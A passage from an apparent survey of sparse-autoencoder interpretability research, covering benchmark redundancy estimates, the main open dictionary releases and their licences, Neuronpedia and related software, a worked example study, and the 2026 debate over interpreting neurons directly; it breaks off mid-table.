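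Similar searches can compare the outputs of different models or examine training data. According to Peng and colleagues, one study found that OLMo2-13B handles archaic spellings in historical texts better than OLMo2-7B. Another examined the human preference data that developers use to train chat models, and found that people chose toxic responses unusually often and tended to reject responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer might not think to check for either pattern. But a dictionary may not be necessary for all such work. Elias Kempf and others argued in a 2026 paper that simple language-model baselines are competitive for comparing models.

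Peng and colleagues also cite work in biology by Etowah Adams and others, who trained autoencoders on protein language models and found latents that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. Researchers can use these latents to form hypotheses about how a protein's structure affects its function, which experiments would have to confirm.

### Measuring redundancy in benchmarks

The Qwen Team used its dictionaries to look for unnecessary questions in benchmarks. A benchmark is redundant if a small sample of its questions ranks models in the same order as the full set. Measuring this directly requires running many models on every question, but *Qwen-Scope* describes an estimate that needs only one model and its dictionary.

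The team records which latents are active on the last token of each question. If F is the number of different latents that the whole benchmark activates, and cₙ is the average share of them that n random questions activate, the redundancy of a benchmark with N questions is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F.

Suppose three questions all activate the same two latents. Any one question covers both latents, so the redundancy is (1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If each question instead activates two latents of its own, one question covers a third of the six latents, two cover two thirds, and three cover them all, so the redundancy is (⅓ + ⅔ + 1)/6, or about 0.33.

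To check the estimate, the team measured redundancy directly with 26 model checkpoints on 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.85. The check is independent because the direct measure uses only the models' scores. But the checkpoints differed mainly in training length and data mixture, so the result may not carry over to a more varied set of models. The team also doesn't report how well a simpler measure would do, such as the number of questions or the similarity of their embeddings. The number of questions can't fully explain redundancy, since GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems, was more redundant than the 3,000-question MMLU-Redux.

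The team also measured overlap between benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates 10% of the latents that MATH activates. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, a symmetric version of this measure correlated at 0.68 with how similarly the two benchmarks scored the models. The correlation rose to 0.76 after the team controlled for general ability using scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

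Based on these figures, the team suggests that a test suite that includes MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. The overlap alone doesn't justify this, because MATH doesn't cover 37% of GSM8K's latents, and some of those may reflect important skills. Comparing model rankings with and without GSM8K would be a more direct test.

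## Which sparse autoencoders have been released openly, and what does each release contain?

Many of the studies described so far used dictionaries that someone else had trained. Training a full set for a large model takes more compute than most research groups have, so the models they can study depend largely on which dictionaries have been published.

### From GPT-2 small to whole model families

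In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released dictionaries for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. Researchers still use them, for example in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). Later in 2024, OpenAI published its own dictionaries for the same model, including some with 131,072 latents. Its repository, *Sparse autoencoders*, also contains the training code and a viewer, but not the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues had trained for GPT-4.

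Google DeepMind (2024) released the first large open set, Gemma Scope, in July 2024, with hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It became the usual choice for outside research. The absorption study, *AxBench* and the probing study on 113 datasets all used it, so much of the evidence in earlier sections comes from one model family and one training recipe. Llama Scope followed in October 2024 with 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four sites (counting transcoders) at each of 32 layers, in two widths.

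Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained only one or two dictionaries per model, but for larger models. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) describes dictionaries for the chat models that the company had used in its own products. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) added two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, one trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics.

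Individual researchers have since trained dictionaries for newer models, including Andy Arditi for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and David Chanin for Gemma 4. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a community release for an even newer model. The table lists the main releases. A dash marks a detail that Goodfire's announcements don't give.

| Date | Release | Models | Layers and sites | Width | Design and L0 |
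|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer: residual stream, attention, MLP | 16k and wider | JumpReLU, several L0 values |
| October 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer: residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32k, 128k | TopK |
| January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 19 and layer 50 | – | L0 of 91 and 121 |
| 2025 | Goodfire | DeepSeek R1 | – | – | – |
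| September 2025 | Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | Several layers: residual stream | 131k | BatchTopK |
| December 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer: residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU with Matryoshka, 10 to 150 |
| May 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer: residual stream | 32k to 128k | TopK, 50 or 100 |
| June 2026 | Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat versions | 1.7B and 4B, every layer: residual stream, attention, MLP. 8B, layers 0 to 8: residual stream | 16k, 65k | JumpReLU, 80 or 160 |
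| June 2026 | Chanin | Gemma 4, including E2B, E4B and 31B | A few layers: residual stream | 65k, 131k | BatchTopK with Matryoshka |
| By September 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Qwen3.8-27B | All 64 layers | 41k | TopK, 50 |

Qwen3-Instruct SAE is the suite by He and colleagues mentioned in an earlier section. In their June 2026 paper, they promised the code and weights "in the coming months", so the row describes what they trained. Neuronpedia's October 2026 list of releases did not include the suite.

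### Inside the two largest suites

Gemma Scope 2 has two parts. The first covers every layer, with two widths (16k and 256k) and two target L0 values (10 and 100). For Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and three sites per layer, that makes 408 autoencoders, plus another 408 for the chat version. The second part covers only four layers per model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, but has more widths, including 64k and, for the residual stream, 1M. Its target L0 values are 10, 50 and 150, so autoencoders with a target L0 of 50 are available only at those four layers.

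The suite also has transcoders with and without skip connections, and crosscoders that span the same four layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B.

*Qwen-Scope* contains 544 dictionaries in 14 groups. Each of the seven models it covers has two groups, and each group has one dictionary per layer. Five of the models are ordinary (dense) transformers. For each of these, the two groups have the same width, but one has an L0 of 50 and the other an L0 of 100. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP parameters on each token. For each of these, one group has 32k latents and an L0 of 50, and the other has 128k latents and an L0 of 100. Because both width and sparsity differ, a user can't tell which is responsible when a latent appears in only one of the two groups.

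### Reading a label

A dictionary labeled "residual stream, layer 12, width 65k, L0 50" takes in the residual stream after layer 12 and has 65,536 latents, of which about 50 are active on an average token. The average latent is therefore active on about one token in 1,300. Some releases use "64k" for the same width, because 65,536 is 64 × 1,024. "256k" and "262k" both mean 262,144.

The label doesn't identify the model, and the layer number means little unless the model is known. Gemma Scope 2 has a dictionary with this label for each of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 270M. Layer 12 is a quarter of the way through the 12B model but about two-thirds of the way through the 270M model. Most of the 12B model's processing happens after layer 12, so the latents there may relate more closely to the input text than to the model's answer.

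Layer numbering also varies between releases. McDougall and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. The *Qwen-Scope* report counts from one, but the released files start at layer 0. McDougall and colleagues' sample code for Gemma 3 4B requests layer 12 from a folder that, according to their table, contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

The L0 in a label may be a target or a range. Gemma Scope 2 files use "small" for 10 to 20 active latents and "medium" for 30 to 60, and a settings file with each dictionary gives the exact figure. Neither the label nor this figure shows how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, or whether it belongs to the base model or the chat model.

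### Choosing a dictionary

The choice of site depends mainly on whether the question is about what a model represents or how it computes something. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream dictionaries at the four selected layers, with 262k latents and a medium L0, for finding latents linked to a behaviour or steering with them. For tracing a circuit, it recommends the transcoders with skip connections, which exist at every layer. Tracing with wide transcoders can take a lot of compute in a large model, so the announcement suggests using 16k latents if resources are limited.

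Steering also needs enough layers after the edit for the change to affect the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents its assistant character and other personas, used SAEs with 65k latents and a medium L0 at layers 9, 17 and 22. It left out layer 29 because few layers follow it and steering there had barely changed the text in early trials.

Width is harder to choose. A wider dictionary is more likely to have a latent for a specific concept, such as one person, but it also splits broad concepts more. In a Matryoshka dictionary, a user can look for broad concepts among the early latents instead of using a separate small dictionary. McDougall and colleagues report that wider dictionaries and higher L0 values improve reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. But those scores don't measure absorption, so they are a weak reason to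 choose the largest dictionary.

If a conclusion depends on one latent, it helps to look for a similar latent in a dictionary with a different width or L0. A latent that appears in only one dictionary could still be useful for steering, but it is poor evidence about the model's own units.

### Base and chat versions

A dictionary also has to suit the exact version of the model. According to the *Qwen-Scope* model page, dictionaries for base models are reasonable for studying further-trained versions in most situations. This advice applies to six of the suite's seven models, which are all base models except Qwen3.5-27B.

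Three of Chanin's base-model dictionaries for Gemma 4 reconstructed the chat model's activations very poorly when Tawfeek (2026) tested them in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*. On ordinary text, explained variance was −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. At layer 7, its squared error was about a thousand times that of predicting the average. Leaving out the worst tokens didn't help, so a few outliers were not the cause.

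The dictionaries recovered after further training on about 25 million tokens from the chat model, a fortieth as many as in the original training. Explained variance rose to between 0.81 and 0.87 with about the same number of active latents. These results come from only one model, with one training run per layer. But measuring reconstruction on the intended model takes minutes, and skipping this check could lead someone to interpret meaningless latents.

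The results also depend on the test text. On seven short passages from the base model, the original dictionaries had explained 87% to 89% of the variance. On passages of 1,024 tokens, Tawfeek measured 19%, 75% and 79% at the three layers. One token in a thousand caused more than half of the squared error at each layer. The activations at these tokens were not unusually long, so the length filters described in the section on training would have missed them. Without these tokens, explained variance was about 90% at every layer. The dictionaries therefore reconstructed most tokens well but failed badly on a rare few, which a short test is unlikely to include.

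### Degrees of openness

Anyone can download the weights of most of these dictionaries, but what comes with them varies.

| Release | Training text | Licence | Chat models | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Public | Apache 2.0 (transcoders) | No | Transcoders |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Private for base models, public prompts for chat models | CC-BY-4.0 | All five sizes | Extra random seeds, multi-layer dictionaries, tutorial |
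| Qwen-Scope | Private | Qwen's own | One of seven | Example code, demo program |
| Gemma 4 dictionaries | Public | None declared | No | Training settings |

Apache 2.0 and CC-BY-4.0 allow almost any use, including commercial use, provided users keep the required notices or give credit. The *Qwen-Scope* page adds a ban on using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, and says that violators automatically lose their permission. A company that wants to steer a product with Qwen-Scope's latents would have to check whether that is allowed.

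If a release has no licence, people can download the files but don't have clear permission to reuse them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with their author's permission, while its other transcoders had standard licences. The language model's licence applies separately from the dictionaries' licence. Gemma 3, for example, has its own terms of use, while the dictionaries for it are CC-BY-4.0.

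Some releases contain little besides weights. *REINS-SAE* provides dictionaries for every layer of the Qwen3.5-4B base model but leaves out the training text and the passages that activate each latent, so users have to run the model on other text to find out what the latents mean. The dictionaries and stored activations for *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) are available only on request because they take up 50 gigabytes.

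At the other extreme, *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* comes with code for collecting activations and training, and uses public text, so others can repeat the whole procedure. Goodfire published its reasoning dataset for DeepSeek R1 along with databases of the passages that most strongly activate each latent. These databases are especially useful because few researchers have the hardware to run R1.

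Labels and evaluation results often come from someone other than the people who trained the dictionary. Neuronpedia adds machine-written labels to many releases, but some latents in its Gemma 4 31B dictionary still have none. Karvonen and colleagues released their dictionaries with SAEBench results, which makes the dictionaries convenient for comparing designs. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* provides dictionaries, trained with leftover computing time, for every residual-stream layer of three Gemma models. It describes their settings as not aggressively tuned.

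Few releases include dictionaries trained with extra random seeds, which are valuable because many latents don't recur when researchers retrain a dictionary. The first Gemma Scope used a single seed, but Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 in each of its four-layer sets. Outsiders therefore don't have to train anything to check whether a latent from these dictionaries recurs.

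### What private training text prevents

Google and Alibaba trained their suites on text from their own pretraining collections, which they don't publish. McDougall and colleagues also used such text for most of their evaluations. Outsiders can apply the dictionaries to any text, but they can't repeat the training or reproduce the published reconstruction figures exactly. They also can't cleanly compare a released dictionary with a new design trained on public text, because any difference may come from the data.

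Rare latents are also harder to interpret. Some that seem dead on public text, like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues managed to activate, may respond to something found mainly in the private collection. Users could search for it if they had the original text.

The obstacle is smaller for the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, because outsiders can approximately repeat that stage by generating similar conversations from the same public prompts.

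### Which current models have dictionaries

Official suites lag behind model releases. In July 2026, Google's page for Gemma Scope still described the Gemma 3 version as the latest, although Gemma 4 was already out. *Many Are My Names* (August 2026) uses Gemma 3 4B partly because it was among the most modern models with official dictionaries.

Independent researchers have released dictionaries for some of the newer models. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, gpt-oss-20b and two sizes of Olmo 3. Its list of models also included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, but it listed no dictionaries for either. The site hosts other interpretability tools, so a model can be listed without having a dictionary. It listed no Kimi or Mistral models, though dictionaries exist for Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023.

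Some releases cover only part of a model. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers one of the model's 80 layers, so users can look for concepts in that layer but can't follow a computation from layer to layer. The releases for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20b in the table cover only the residual stream. Researchers who want to trace circuits with transcoders mostly have to use older models, such as Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Hansen, for example, links to a set of open cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3.

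A release can also cover a narrow range of subjects. Qwen3.8-27B-Scope has a dictionary for every layer, but each was trained only on code, using 110 million unique tokens. Gemma Scope used billions of tokens of general text. The Qwen3.8 dictionaries should suit questions about programming, but they may lack latents for subjects that rarely appear in code.

### Why outsiders can't do this for closed models

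Training or using a dictionary requires the model's activations, which a researcher can get only by running the model with access to its internals. Companies that sell access to a closed model return its text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Even if Anthropic published the weights of a dictionary for Claude, outsiders would have no activations to encode with it and couldn't use its latents to steer Claude.

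The companies can do such work themselves, as the OpenAI and Anthropic studies in earlier sections show. The same division applies to newer methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to translate an activation into a written description and back. They used the method at Anthropic to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but the trained versions they published are for open models.

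Outsiders can feed text written by a closed model into an open model and inspect the active latents. These may reveal patterns in the text, but they reflect how the open model represents it and don't show how the closed model produced it.

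## How do feature browsers, datasets and software support independent research?

A downloaded dictionary contains only weights, so to use it a researcher has to run the language model, collect passages that activate each latent, label the latents and write code to edit them. Public websites, datasets and software libraries now provide much of this, so even someone without a GPU can look up a latent and test it.

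### What Neuronpedia shows

The main public browser is Neuronpedia, which offers more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data. Each latent has its own page. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the page shows machine-written labels, the passages that activate the latent most, and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Users can enter their own text to see where the latent activates. They can also vote on labels, propose better ones and save latents to shared lists.

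One Neuronpedia page shows a latent labelled "references to neurons in brain-related contexts". The latent is active on 0.033% of tokens. It promotes the tokens "neurons", "neuronal" and "cortical", which supports the label.

On another page, a latent from an early MLP layer of Gemma 2 2B is labeled as representing the names of artists and their works, but it is active on 8.8% of tokens in a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. Artists' names can't make up that much of ordinary text, and the tokens the latent promotes most include "ers" and "PHPExcel", which don't fit the label either. The label may describe only the strongest activations.

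Users can search for latents by label or by activation. Label search compares the meaning of the query with the meaning of each label, so it can miss a relevant latent whose label is bad. Activation search runs the user's text through the model and lists the most active latents, including any that have no labels.

### Steering and circuit graphs in a browser

The site can also steer a model and show its normal and steered replies side by side. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes three ways to steer a model. The table shows how each changes an activation's component along a direction of length 1 when the strength is 5.

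| Method | Component was 2 | Component was 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction times the strength | 7 | 13 |
| Multiply the existing component by the strength | 10 | 40 |
| Cap the component at the strength | 2 | 5 |

Adding is the default. Users can fix the random seed to reproduce a reply, and they can upload their own directions, such as one from a probe. This makes it easy to try a latent and a simpler baseline on the same prompts.

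Neuronpedia draws an attribution graph for a prompt the user enters, like the Dallas and Austin graph in an earlier section. Users can pin the important nodes, group them under a name and, for some models, steer them from within the graph. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built the underlying library, circuit-tracer, with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the library in May 2025.

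Grouping nodes by hand takes time. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a pipeline that automates this. On prompts that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state before its capital, the pipeline produced a group for that step in 97 of 100 cases. The researchers also annotated graphs for 200 Wikipedia prompts and had a language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention.

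### Access to the data and code

Programs can use the same functions through Neuronpedia's programming interface (API). Han and colleagues used it to get the example passages and activation values for their tests of *SAGE*, so their method and the baseline started from the same evidence. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses the API to generate a graph, measure its latents on new prompts and group those that behave alike.

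Analysing a whole dictionary through the API is slow. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers bulk downloads for some dictionaries. Users can request others by email and usually wait no more than 48 hours.

Neuronpedia released its code and data in March 2025. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, with over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. A research group can run its own copy of the site, load its own dictionaries and keep the results private until publication.

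Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It returned to neurons on a much larger scale in November 2026, when it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. At most about 15% of the neurons therefore have an explanation. The site's introduction now gives the number of models as ten.

### Who runs and pays for it

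Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia and is its primary contributor. Decode Research operates it, and Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, handles Decode's funds. Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) states that the project has no advertisements and no plans to make money. Decode says the code and data are under the MIT licence, which lets others copy, change and sell them.

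### Software for training, labelling and editing

SAELens is the usual starting point for working with a released dictionary. It downloads the weights under a standard name, encodes and reconstructs activations, and can train new dictionaries in most of the designs described earlier. Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens, and both belong to the same organisation.

The dictionary_learning library, by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, is mainly for training sparse autoencoders. It implements many designs in one codebase, which helps researchers compare them under the same conditions. The non-profit research group EleutherAI maintains another training library, Sparsify, for TopK autoencoders and transcoders. Sparsify streams activations instead of storing them.

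EleutherAI also provides Delphi, which writes labels and scores them by methods such as detection and fuzzing. When EleutherAI introduced the pipeline in 2024, it estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

All these tools depend on software that can read and change a model's activations. TransformerLens uses the same names for the parts of many models, so code written for one often works on another. Nnsight works with a model's original code and can send an experiment to a remote server, which helps when the model is too large for the researcher's computer.

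Neuronpedia's own system, interp-engine, became open source in August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard places where a user can read or edit activations. For large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers, a widely used library for running open models. Lin's team checked the outputs for more than 50 models against other software and found errors in some of those tools. Such an error could affect every study that used the tool, so important results are worth repeating with a second library.

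For circuit analysis, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. A later version of the software can also run other models through nnsight, but it still needs transcoders trained for each model.

### A small study from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Gemma 3 4B has a latent for questions that assume something false. The results below are invented, but the model, dictionary and tools are real.

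To choose a dictionary, the researcher follows the advice of McDougall and colleagues and takes a residual-stream dictionary with 64k latents and a medium L0. The dictionary is for layer 17 of the chat model, halfway through the network, and SAELens can load it. The researcher first checks whether it reconstructs the activations on the study's own prompts.

A researcher can write contrasting prompts in groups of four. One group asks when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, when Curie won it in Literature, when Toni Morrison won it in Literature, and when Morrison won it in Chemistry. The second and fourth questions assume something false. Every name and every prize appears equally often in questions with true and false premises, so a latent for chemistry can't separate the two kinds. Fifty such groups give 100 questions of each kind.

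The researcher records which latents are active on the last token before the answer and ranks them by score. A latent's score is the share of false questions that activate it minus the share of true ones. If the top latent is active on 80 of 100 false questions and 10 of 100 true ones, its score is 0.7. If all 65,536 latents were each active on a random half of the questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 and the highest would be about 0.3, so 0.7 is worth following up.

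The researcher looks up the top 20 latents on Neuronpedia. The first is labeled "expressions of disagreement". The passages that activate it most strongly are corrections in online forums, and it makes the model more likely to output "actually" and "incorrect". This fits the idea that the latent responds to false assumptions, but it could also respond to any unlikely combination of a person and a prize.

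The researcher then tests the label on new text. The question "When did Winston Churchill win the Nobel Prize in Literature?" can separate the two explanations because its premise sounds false but is true. If the latent is active on many questions like this, it probably responds to surprise. The researcher also tries false premises on other subjects, such as asking when Portugal hosted the Summer Olympics (it never has). If the latent is active only on questions about Nobel Prizes, it needs a narrower label.

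The researcher sets the latent to zero on the 100 questions that contain a false assumption and keeps the reconstruction error. The model might correct the assumption in 70 answers before the edit and 40 after it. The researcher then repeats the edit on 20 other latents as controls, to check whether the drop is specific to this one.

The control latents must be active on these questions, since setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing. For the same reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) drew its random controls from latents whose activations differed between the two versions of at least one training example. It used 425,984 Gemma Scope latents across 26 layers, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 differed on any one input. In the Nobel study, the controls should also have activation strengths similar to the chosen latent's. If removing them leaves between 66 and 72 corrections,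 the drop to 40 is specific to the chosen latent.

Editing the latent on ordinary questions shows whether the edit makes answers worse in general. Removing the difference between the average activations on false and true questions, instead of editing the latent, shows whether the dictionary was needed.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) identifies a latent by its model, dictionary and index, and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. Another group would need somewhat more detail than this to repeat the whole study.

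| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, chat format and numerical precision |
| Dictionary | Release, site, layer, width and L0 |
| Latents | Index of the chosen latent and of every control |
| Prompts | Full text, including prompts left out of the analysis |
| Selection | Token position, ranking rule and number of pages read |
| Label | Wording, the model that wrote it and the date of access |
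| Edit | New value, tokens edited and treatment of the error |
| Output | Sampling settings, random seed and rule for counting corrections |
| Software | Name and version of each library |

### The hardware this takes

Gemma 3 4B takes up 8 to 9 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The dictionary has two matrices of 2,560 × 65,536 numbers, about 336 million in total, which take up 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. The model and dictionary fit together on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, with room for short prompts. The *Gemma Scope 2* model page links to Google Colab and Kaggle, which provide notebooks on rented or free hardware.

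If Neuronpedia offers steering for the model, part of the study needs no GPU. The site allows 240 steering requests an hour, so testing one latent and 20 controls on 100 questions takes almost nine hours. But the site's default method adds a fixed amount to the activation rather than setting the latent to zero, so a negative strength that cancels the latent on one question will be too strong or too weak on another.

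### What outsiders have found

Several results in earlier sections, such as the absorption study's findings on Gemma Scope, came from people who had not trained the dictionaries they studied. Outsiders have also used such dictionaries to study the model itself. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) selected 2,529 latents in Gemma 2 2B related to agency, events and the world of a story. Removing them lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for English stories by 9.1 percentage points compared with removing random latents, from a baseline of 82.7%. Accuracy also fell by 5.0 to 7.6 points in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. The effects on most question-answering and factual tests were smaller, and some scores rose. The latents therefore seem to matter more for stories than for text in general, though such a large set gives only a coarse picture of the mechanism.

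Public weights also let outsiders check whether published quality figures are misleading. Delisle and Tan showed that one dominant direction can make reconstruction look better than it is, and they measured five releases on the same Wikipedia text: Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The problem was minor for a 16k Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, where the unexplained variance was 22.6% in total and 23.8% without the dominant direction.

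Delisle and Tan could not exactly repeat the conditions for Qwen-Scope, because its developers filtered out unusually long activations without giving the threshold. Instead, they tried limits of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length.

Stored labels and scores can be checked in the same way. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates whether patterns in the test items can reveal the right answers regardless of the explanation. Its data include Neuronpedia's stored tests for Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries. The researchers wrote their own version of the site's fuzzing code and compared it with the original on 2,030 stored runs. The two versions marked the same tokens in all 50,699 test items. The researchers could compare them this exactly because Neuronpedia had published both its code and its data.

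### Old labels and missing labels

Neuronpedia can keep showing a label long after better labelling models become available. One GPT-2 small latent has the label "internet links or technical terms" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "references to technical specifications and product details" from GPT-4o mini. Only the first would lead a reader to expect the latent to activate on a page of web links, and neither label has a score. In June 2025, Neuronpedia added a labelling method that also uses the tokens a latent promotes, which helps with latents that mainly make the model produce a particular word. Older labels don't benefit unless someone regenerates them.

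Newer labels also have gaps. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 latents that distinguished good summaries from bad ones inside models acting as judges. Neuronpedia had no label for 27 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had written the labels for the rest. Only a few of those labels concerned anything like writing quality, and many were about numbers or code.

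The labels may be wrong, or the latents may respond to something in the judging prompt that happens to correlate with quality, such as the numbers in a rating scale. Researchers would have to test the latents on summaries to find out, because the labels are based on other text.

### Dependence on hosts and on one dictionary

A website's operator can withdraw a service that studies depend on. Goodfire released a public demo and API with *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, which the company has deprecated as of February 2026. The dictionaries Goodfire released openly are still usable, and Neuronpedia hosts the one for Llama 3.3 70B. A website may also offer only some functions for a dictionary. When Neuronpedia listed EleutherAI's dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B in 2025, users could browse the latents but could not search by running their own text.

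Neuronpedia's code and data are open, so someone else could take over if the site closed, though they would have to pay for storage and for GPUs to run the models. One small, donor-funded organisation maintains both the main browser and a widely used library, so a loss of funding could affect both. Anthropic is one of the funders and also developed several of the methods on the site.

Studies that use the same dictionary can also share its mistakes. If ten groups find the same latent in the same Gemma Scope file, they have confirmed only that the file contains it. In the Nobel study, the researcher could repeat the ranking with a dictionary of another width or, where one exists, one trained from another random seed. The latent will have a different index in the new dictionary, so the researcher has to match latents by their directions and the questions that activate them.

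## Is a separately trained dictionary needed at all?

A separately trained dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained, and many of its latents change when researchers retrain it. In 2026, several groups tried to interpret activations without one. Some went back to the network's own neurons, which need no extra training, and others trained language models to describe activations in English.

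### What a neuron adds

In many recent language models, a neuron computes two numbers from x, the input to the MLP, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation a is about −5.7. If g · x is −6, the first factor is about −0.015, and the activation is close to zero. The neuron then adds a × w, a multiple of the fixed vector w, to the residual stream. Because a can be positive or negative, researchers often study a neuron's two signs, or poles, separately.

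The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, whereas a transcoder for the same MLP has a reconstruction error that researchers have to add back as an error node.

### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Cammarata's informal Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* started the current debate in October 2026. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition.

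Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several specific ones. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated concepts together instead.

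Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These inputs look unrelated to anyone who hasn't followed the neuron through training.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In OpenAI's 2023 study, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

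Cammarata says the new figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Recursive generalization makes the estimate harder to test, because almost any two concepts can seem related with enough intermediate steps.

### Goodfire's tests

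*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers zeroed all but the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

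AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison passages were random text, which can make an overly broad description look accurate.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. The predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
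- **Writing new text.** From the descriptions, a model could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these tests because it measures whether the description captures what matters for the model's computation. It covers only strong activations, but according to Tigges and colleagues, these have most of the effect on later computation.

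### A smaller share but a larger number

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on a token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary (dense) transformers.

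| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
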